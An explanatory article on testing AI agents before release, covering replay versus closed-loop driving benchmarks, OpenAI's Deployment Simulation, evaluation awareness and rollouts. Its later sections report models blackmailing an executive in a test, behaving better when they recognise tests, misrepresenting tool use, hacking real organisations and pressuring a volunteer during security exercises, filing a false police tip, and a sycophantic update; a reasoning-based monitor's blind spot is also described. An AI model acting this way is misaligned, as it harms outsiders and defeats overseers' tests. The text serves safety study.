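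Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models and tested them both on recorded data and by having them drive. Among the better half, the correlation between average steering error and success in reaching the destination was only 0.39 in strength, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Two models had similar average steering errors, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trials. The model that crashed made a large error in a turn, which hardly affected its average. When the researchers used steering error to pick the best model in 12 comparisons, they picked the best driver in only six.

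The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers added recordings from cameras that pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. These cameras showed roughly what a car would see after turning away from the human's path, so the test covered some of the situations that a model's own mistakes create.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that the two kinds of test could even rank systems in opposite orders. They used nuPlan, a simulator that is based on 1,300 hours of real driving and scores planners from 0 to 100. In its closed-loop tests, the other cars can follow their recorded paths or react to the car under test.

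| What controls the car | Replay | Closed loop, other cars follow the recording | Closed loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| A learned planner | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The rule, which is more than 20 years old, did badly in replay partly because it sometimes chose a different lane from the human driver. This lowered its score even when the lane was safe. The learned planner had the best replay score but received no information about other vehicles. It extended the car's recent motion along the planned route, and in closed-loop tests its small errors could build up until the car left the road. The human's own path scored 14 points lower when the other cars reacted, because a fixed path cannot adjust to their reactions.

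The researchers then built a planner that scored 84 in replay and over 90 in both closed-loop tests, so a system can do well in both replay and closed-loop testing. But a gate that used only replay scores would have ranked the planner that ignored traffic higher.

### Better replay scores

Since then, researchers have tried to design replay scores that predict driving better. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 models on longer and harder simulated routes than the 2018 study used. Two scores that had done well in that study had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with overall driving quality. A new score, which gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, had a correlation of 0.69.

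NAVSIM, a widely used replay benchmark, checks whether a proposed four-second path would hit anything or leave the road, and how far along the route it would get. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM and closed-loop scores for eight systems. The rank correlation was 0.90, and the two scores ranked 25 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order. For seven systems scored on their distance from the human's path, the researchers found no significant correlation with closed-loop scores.

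This is good evidence that a replay score can help to rank systems, although a sample of eight systems is small. The score is still a poor guide to how well a system drives. The eight systems' NAVSIM scores ranged from 83 to 94, while the share of closed-loop routes they completed without a violation ranged from 16% to 70%.

One of the ranking errors involved SafeDrive, which had the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It came third overall, but fell to fifth in the closed-loop test because it drove too slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest that a car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses about 2% on one part of its score, but on a longer route it may miss a green light, wait for the next one and eventually run out of time. Recorded traffic can also make reckless driving look safe. If the model cuts in front of another car, that car continues on its recorded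 path, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve.

### Simple turns

The newest study shows that a replay test can miss a basic failure. In November 2026, Gao, Gao and colleagues, in *LaWanle*, tested six leading driving models on 269 ordinary turns in three simulators that reconstruct real roads. Four of the models had been scored on NAVSIM's recorded frames, where 86% to 95% of the turns they planned succeeded. When the six models had to drive the turns themselves, they passed 36% on average, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. The highest pass rate for any model in any simulator was 68%. The car most often failed by leaving the road or hitting something beside it, and only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles for which the model was at fault.

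The researchers measured one model's error rate in both kinds of situation that Ross and colleagues distinguish. At the human driver's recorded positions inside a junction, the model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human's path on 2% to 3% of frames. The rate rose to 12% when the model drove on from its own positions.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether small errors caused the failures. They selected turns that three models normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. When this pointed the car toward a model's weaker side, the model failed about a fifth to a third of the turns, depending on the model. They also reran failed turns, correcting each plan by the car's heading error, which was typically less than 2 degrees. About half of these turns then succeeded, while rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction fixed almost none.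 On straight roads, most of the models could steer back after drifting and performed much better.

Training a lane-keeping model on its own mistakes helped it pass more turns. The researchers started with an openly available model that passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Training on recorded drives raised this to 51%, and further training with DAgger raised it to 76%. Without the examples from situations the model itself had reached, the pass rate was nine percentage points lower in that simulator and 14 and 15 points lower in the other two.

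Closed-loop scores also depend on the simulator. Five models in the comparison had been developed or reported on one of the three simulators, and they passed 64% of the turns on that simulator but only 36% on the other two. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

### When replay is good enough

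In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) conclude that replay scores can be a good proxy for driving performance. They trained models of one design at different sizes on about 447,000 hours of human driving. As they used more computing power for training, the models predicted recorded driving better and also failed less often in closed-loop simulation. They suggest that earlier studies found otherwise because those studies compared models with different designs, sizes and training goals.

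In continuous deployment, a team usually compares a new version with its own previous one. If the change is small, this comparison may be closer to Waymo's experiment than to a comparison of unrelated models. But Baniodeh and colleagues first adjusted every model in a closed-loop simulation to make them about equally assertive. That removed much of the difference in driving style that made NAVSIM's scores misleading for SafeDrive. Aich and colleagues' 82 models were also variants of one basic design, and ordinary replay scores still predicted their driving poorly.

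A team can check this for its own system. The shop could run ten past versions of the refund agent on recorded complaints and against simulated customers, then see whether the two tests rank the versions in the same order. If the rankings match, replay could serve as a quick first check for similar changes. Switching to another language model would need a fresh comparison because it is a different kind of change.

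### Reweighting old logs

Statisticians can use off-policy evaluation to estimate a new policy's results from an old policy's logs. Suppose the old refund agent, faced with a broken kettle, randomly paid immediately half the time and asked for a photograph the other half, while the new version always pays immediately. The shop can estimate the new version's results by ignoring the conversations in which the old agent asked for a photograph and counting each of the others twice. This works because the customers who were paid immediately were chosen at random, so they are a fair sample of all customers with broken kettles.

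In general, the shop gives each logged conversation i a weight,

wᵢ = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

which multiplies, over all the steps, the new version's probability of taking the logged action divided by the old version's. If Rᵢ is 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one, the estimated success rate is the average of wᵢRᵢ over all n conversations.

This works well for one decision but breaks down over long runs. If the old agent took the new version's choice half the time at each of 20 steps, the share of logs that match all the way through is

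0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000.

A shop with a million logged conversations would expect to find about one match, which would count roughly a million times. It would have a 39% chance of finding none.

The number of logs needed grows just as fast. If the new version's true success rate is 90% and the shop wants a standard error of five percentage points, this method needs about 400 logs for one decision and about 380 million for 20. Each further decision doubles the number. At a million complaints a year, the shop would need 380 years to collect enough logs for 20 decisions.

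More logs match when the two versions agree more often. If they agree 90% of the time at each step, about 12% of 20-step logs match, but only about 1 in 38,000 100-step logs do. Statisticians can limit the largest weights, or use a second model to predict what would have happened after the two versions chose different actions. These methods make the estimate vary less, but can make it consistently wrong. Aich and colleagues note that off-policy estimates vary widely in complex settings, and that most research on them uses much simpler problems than city driving.

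The method also works only if the old agent sometimes took every action that the new one might take. If the old agent never offered store credit, reweighting its logs can't show how customers respond to it. If it always made the same choice in the same situation, the logs contain no alternatives to compare. The shop must also know how likely the old agent was to take each action. A language model writes a slightly different message every time, so the shop would have to sort messages into groups such as "asks for a photograph" and estimate how often the agent chose each group.

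### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation avoids most of these difficulties by replaying a conversation only up to the next response. The method, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026), uses recent ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues draw a random sample of user messages from conversations with an earlier model, after removing identifying information. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the new model write the next response. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. A language model then grades each response for known kinds, such as inventing the output of a tool or claiming to have finished work that isn't done. The share of bad responses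 is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI uses the same graders to measure the real rate and check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent, programs that call the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The main results therefore concern ordinary chat.

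According to OpenAI's summary, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 7. The forecasts also separated rare behaviours from common ones well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The researchers compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases (92%), and the usual test did so in seven (54%).

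The gap is smaller than it looks. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where neither model gave a bad response in the test, so the test predicted no change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, Deployment Simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times. A team also can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so it can't use the method only in the cases where it does best.

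### No better than assuming no change

In a harder test, Williams and colleagues used Deployment Simulation to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and compared its forecasts with a simple one that each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. Deployment Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, so the no-change forecast was hard to beat. The simulation had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less.

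The researchers publicly registered their forecasts in advance, which makes this a fairer test than most. They filed the first set before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and filed a revised set about six weeks later, before looking at the real rates. After looking, they corrected two errors, both of which had favoured their method. Their method estimated GPT-5.4's rates better than the difficult prompts did for six of nine behaviours, but they no longer treat this advantage as a confirmed result.

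The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three. Anyone using the simulation to decide whether to release the model would have expected a large improvement, but the rate more than tripled.

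To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own release. This removed any difference in what users wrote, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. That error caused most of the largest misses. Without it, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They mainly suspect that the software they used to generate responses differed from the live service's, and they have since fixed this.

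For single chat responses, old conversations were a reasonable substitute for new ones, at least between closely related models. The researchers also tried simulating several turns and saw no clear improvement, but most of the behaviours they tracked are visible in one response. Detecting a refund agent that handles the first message well but gives in at the fifth would require a longer test.

Older and simpler recordings predict agents' behaviour less accurately. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were, on average, within about a factor of three of the real rates. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

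### Simulated tools

An agent's next response can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each call depends on files and services that have changed since the recording. If the refund agent looks up an order from March, today's order system will show it as already refunded. Recreating the old state is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model use live tools could do real damage.

OpenAI had another language model play the part of the tools. For this experiment it used about 120,000 sessions in which its own employees had worked with a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, and simulated what an agent based on GPT-5.5 would do. The researchers gave the tool simulator four aids:

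- The original session, so that it could return the same result if the new agent made the same call.
- The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated copy where it could run commands.
- A database of past tool calls and the responses they received.
- Access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the real and simulated versions of a session's last turn and asked which was real. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

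This is an impressive result, but a convincing tool response can still be wrong. If the refund agent tries to refund an order twice, the real payment system might refuse. A simulated reply of "refund accepted" would look normal but give the shop the wrong forecast. GPT-5.4 was also both the simulator and the judge, so it may have missed faults that another model would notice. More direct evidence comes from simulating GPT-5.4 with its own sessions, where the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI).

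The original session also becomes less useful as the new agent's actions diverge further from the old agent's, because the simulator must generate more of the environment without recorded results to copy.

### Rare failures and new abilities

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. They suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the imbalance. For example, if disputes over orders worth more than £1,000 make up 1 in 1,000 conversations, the shop could make them half of its sample and give each one a weight of 0.002 when it estimates the overall rate. Like other targeted tests, this helps only if the failures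 occur in the kinds of conversation where the shop expects them.

New abilities are harder to test, because old conversations may never lead the new model to use them. If the shop lets its agent cancel deliveries for the first time, last month's recordings won't include a customer who cancelled through the agent and asked it to undo the cancellation an hour later, because the old agent told customers to phone the courier. The shop has to write those cases itself and let the agent act in them.

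## Can a test environment be both realistic and harmless?

To find out how its refund agent handles a cancelled delivery, a shop has to let the agent cancel one. If the shop connects the agent to the courier's real system, a mistake will stop a real customer's parcel. The shop can avoid this by building an imitation with an invented courier and customers, but the agent may recognise the imitation and behave differently in it.

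The price-lookup service raises neither problem, because a test lookup is harmless and returns the same price that a customer would see.

### How easily a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured it in GPT-5.2 using conversations from real use, from Deployment Simulation (which replays real conversations up to the next response), and from six conventional test sets.

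The researchers took three measurements. First, they gave each complete conversation to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or from a test. Second, they searched the model's reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Third, they looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody will check the work.

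| Source of the conversations | Fresh copy labelled it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning showed metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| Private coding test | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
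| Public mathematics test | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Private question-answering test | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

The fresh copy relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The fresh copy labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. This is encouraging but partly expected, because each simulated conversation was real until its last response. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations from its own release, and a new model continuing an older model's conversations might notice more signs of a test.

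The first column shows what a model can recognise when asked. GPT-5.2 mentioned alignment tests much less often in its own reasoning, but the figures in the second column may be too low because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR did not think the argument covered simple reasoning, such as noticing a test.

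For the shop, the danger is a test result that is precise and wrong. Suppose its agent makes improper payments in 2% of the conversations it takes for real and 0.1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises every conventional test, the measured rate will be 0.1%. If it also mistakes 5.38% of real conversations for tests, its rate with customers will be

0.9462 × 2% + 0.0538 × 0.1% ≈ 1.9%,

or 19 times as high. Running the same tests more often would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.1%.

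### Does recognition change behaviour?

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025), a study published by Anthropic, put language models in charge of e-mail at an invented company. The models learned that an executive planned to replace them and was hiding an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test.

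This comparison doesn't prove that recognition made the model behave better, because the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found causal evidence of this effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by OpenAI and the outside testing organisation Apollo Research. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Models took these actions less often when they were aware that their alignment was being tested, and more often when they were unaware of it. Anti-scheming training had cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but the researchers could not rule out that better recognition of tests explained part of the drop.

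In these studies, awareness made models look safer than they were, but it can also make them look less safe. In a hacking exercise, a model may attack a computer because it thinks the computer is part of the exercise, when it might have refused to attack a real target. A team therefore can't correct for awareness just by assuming that its agent will behave somewhat worse after deployment.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

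Ordinary software can behave differently in a test too, if somebody programs it to. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test from signals such as the car's speed, the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which made the deception public in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

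Repeating the official test on any number of cars would never have exposed the excess emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University found them by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving on ordinary roads.

People at Volkswagen wrote the rule for recognising a test, so an investigator with the source code could find it. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone writing such a rule, so inspecting the shop's code for the refund agent would not reveal this ability.

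The remedy is also harder to apply to the refund agent. A car full of measuring equipment is about as safe on a public road as any other car, so the researchers could make their test realistic without adding much danger. An equally realistic test of the refund agent would use the real payment system, where its mistakes could pay out real money.

### Exercises with an open connection

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

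The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500, so a test of a few hundred runs would probably have found no such access.

All three incidents happened in exercises in which a model has to break into an imitation network and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and Claude had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

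In one exercise, the imitation company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, publicly available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude Mythos 5 used information from one of them to get further into a security company's network. In the third exercise, an unreleased research model entered one company's systems, concluded that they were real, and stopped.

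The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledged that it would have found the problem sooner if it had checked the connections before the tests or monitored the runs live.

Irregular also found that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company. An unnamed source said in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* that the tests had internet access to make them realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

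### An open connection by choice

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools and show what a capable attacker could do. It had also turned off the model developers' filters against misuse, as testers commonly do to measure a model's full abilities.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a security exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

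The agents' activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on the 28th and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring for the exercise.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, an instruction AISI had not previously thought necessary. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved.

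The open connection also made the test a less reliable measurement. AISI had meant the runs to be separate attempts, but one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not all independent.

AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world, or to what extent they thought it was fictional. Making the environment realistic had put outsiders in danger, and the agents may still have treated what they saw as a test.

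### A fourth incident and a change of view

Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs. In August, while collecting records for METR, the company found a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems in January after failing to find a way to abandon its task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

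Few companies could afford such a search, and most would have much less data. But The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a legal duty to report serious incidents begins only when a company knows about them.

The September assessment also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, Anthropic had considered the incidents closer to a failure of its test setup than of alignment. The models had said they believed they were in a simulation, as the prompt had told them. By the end of August, Anthropic was describing the incidents as both kinds of failure. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

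The researchers restarted models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it clearer that Mythos 5 was dealing with real systems, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single results from the runs to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system.

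Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which the company calls biased reasoning. The other problem, which it calls recklessness, is that a model keeps trying to finish a task even when this could do harm.

The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented much of the damage. The research model had stopped by itself, and in July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. But when the researchers reran parts of that attack, the model usually continued.

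A team that only repaired its network would still have a model that might cause harm when the next safeguard failed. The Next Web treats the incidents mainly as a problem with testing suppliers, and a sealed network would have prevented all four, as Anthropic itself says. But AISI's incident involved no accidental connection, and the models did not all respond to an open connection in the same way.

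Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now built a harmless copy of the Mythos 5 incident. In this copy, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

Both newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may greatly overstate how often they would do the same to a real company. It may also be no overstatement, because Mythos 5 has said that it was in a simulation when it wasn't. Researchers can't settle the question with a harmless copy, and repeating the original would be irresponsible.

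### A false tip to the police

A test can affect outsiders without involving hacking. In July 2026, Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, the model filled in and submitted the page's form, claiming to remember somebody who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

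Anthropic discovered the false tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police system had marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. The police department still called the delay "unacceptable".

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit sending forms. Somebody testing the refund agent could easily make a similar mistake, for example by prohibiting it from paying refunds but forgetting that the agent can e-mail the courier.

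Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with several other actions from tests and internal work, and describes them as having minimal effects and being much less serious than the security incidents. This seems fair for the tip, although its effects were minimal partly because a spam filter caught it. If the message had reached a detective, it could have wasted time on a murder case, and the company could not have corrected it for more than two months.

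AISI found its incident within about three days because somebody was watching the network. Anthropic took more than two months to find the false tip and about seven months to find the January incident. In August, it explained that it had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards.

### Outside investigators

Most of this evidence comes from the organisations that ran the tests. Anthropic said its normal safeguards would have prevented the July incidents. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nobody outside the company could check this while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the record of the Mythos 5 run, and its September tests mostly supported its claim. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents, and the checks in its coding product would have blocked two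 of them.

METR has begun to provide an outside view. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could remove material from the published report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

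Six days is a short time to study an incident of that size. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would have the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's staff.

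According to The Decoder, METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the underlying causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that any agent had hacked an outsider.

### What each remedy costs in realism

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for security tests that the company now follows and asks its outside testers to follow. By default, the test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no connection except to the model. The testers have to verify this isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for gaps in the sandbox first, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop if it finds one.

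Isolation is the most dependable of these remedies, but it makes a test less realistic. An agent in a sealed sandbox can't download a tool it needs or consult a real website. If its job is to browse the web, it has to work with saved or imitation pages, which may not respond properly when it does something unexpected.

As a compromise, AISI plans to allow only particular connections in its security exercises and to require a reason for each grant of internet access. A team could also let an agent read live services without changing them, as OpenAI did for its tool simulator. But reading isn't always harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts another case from Anthropic's October disclosure, in which Mythos 5 took data from a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

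Anthropic also requires every prompt to state what the exercise includes and what the model may do. Testers should phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as factual claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the factual claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat every real system it finds as part of the simulation.

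Instructions that warn an agent about its limits make a test less realistic if the agent won't have them in service. A refund agent that behaves well after a detailed warning may behave worse without one when a customer asks for money. The shop can avoid this by putting the same limits in the system prompt it uses with real customers.

Another rule is to confirm that the task has a permitted solution, because agents that get stuck tend to look for other ways to complete it. This makes a test safer, but real work includes impossible tasks, such as refunding an order that doesn't exist or using a website that is down. If every test has a permitted solution, the team never learns what its agent does without one, and some of the 2026 incidents occurred in that situation. Anthropic now runs tests with impossible tasks separately, in an environment that simulates the outside world.

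Live monitoring reduces realism less because it changes nothing until it intervenes. Anthropic's new monitor checks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. When the company tested its live monitors on the recorded incidents, they reliably detected the behaviour. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated everything as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. A monitor should therefore not rely only on the agent's own account of where it is.

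When a monitor ends a run, it also prevents the team from seeing what the model would have done next. If a monitor had stopped the research model at its first contact with a real system, Anthropic would not have known that the model could recognise its mistake and withdraw. In a test on live systems, losing that information is clearly better than allowing the attack. In a sealed sandbox, the team can let the run continue and learn more.

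Anthropic also paused outside security tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. A pause doesn't make later tests less realistic, but the developer learns nothing new about a model's dangerous abilities while the tests are off, and has less time for testing if the release date doesn't move.

Bot Mutiny reports that in October, Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It moved some public tests offline and stopped running others. This rule would have prevented the false police tip, but for now it also prevents Anthropic from using these evaluations to see how a new model behaves on the live web.

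### A test environment for the refund agent

The shop has an easier task than the security testers, because it knows which outside systems its agent needs. Many payment companies offer a test mode that accepts the same requests as the real system but moves no money. The shop can send the agent's e-mails to an inbox that only its testers read, and build a stand-in for the courier. The test machines should hold no passwords for the real services, so that a wrong setting alone can't turn a test payment into a real one. Before each batch of tests, a program can try to reach an outside address from the test machine and cancel the batch if it gets through.

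The shop can then remove the clearest signs of a test. The agent should see orders as varied and untidy as real ones, with invented names and addresses, rather than "Test Customer 1" buying one item for £10.00. Complaints should contain spelling mistakes and irrelevant details. To check this, the team can repeat OpenAI's first measurement by giving a language model a mixture of test conversations and real ones (with personal details removed) and asking which are which. If the model picks out nearly all the tests, the team should distrust any good results from them and look for the details that made them recognisable.

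A few of the complaints should have no proper solution, and the agent should always be able to stop and pass a case to a member of staff. If the agent mishandles these complaints, the shop loses only imaginary money.

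## What can a limited release and a rollback do about harmful actions?

Some of the agent's mistakes will first appear with real customers, however carefully the shop builds its test environment. A canary release can limit how many customers a bad version reaches, and a rollback can remove that version. Together they work well for software that answers requests. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe released its programming interfaces 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases because they failed checks. Reliability stayed above 99.999%, although Stripe did not publish how many of the 1,100 were false alarms.

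A canary protects users under four conditions, all of which an agent can break: harm grows with the share of traffic, faults show up in the chosen metrics, they appear before the trial ends, and users in one group do not affect those in the other.

### How much harm a 1% release can do

A 1% canary cuts the cost of overpaid refunds to about 1% of what it would be in a full release, but, as with a data leak, it does little to limit an action that affects something all customers share. An agent that can delete the order database can erase every customer's orders while handling a single complaint, including those of the 99% outside the canary. Before the canary starts, the shop should work out the worst thing that one conversation could do. If one conversation could issue an unlimited refund or copy the whole customer list, removing that permission helps much more than shrinking the canary from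 5% to 1%.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

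OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which work much like a canary. A small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it released the model because of the users' response. In his commentary *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the experts.

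A larger A/B test would only have measured people's approval more precisely, which would not have helped because the fault itself made them rate the model more highly.

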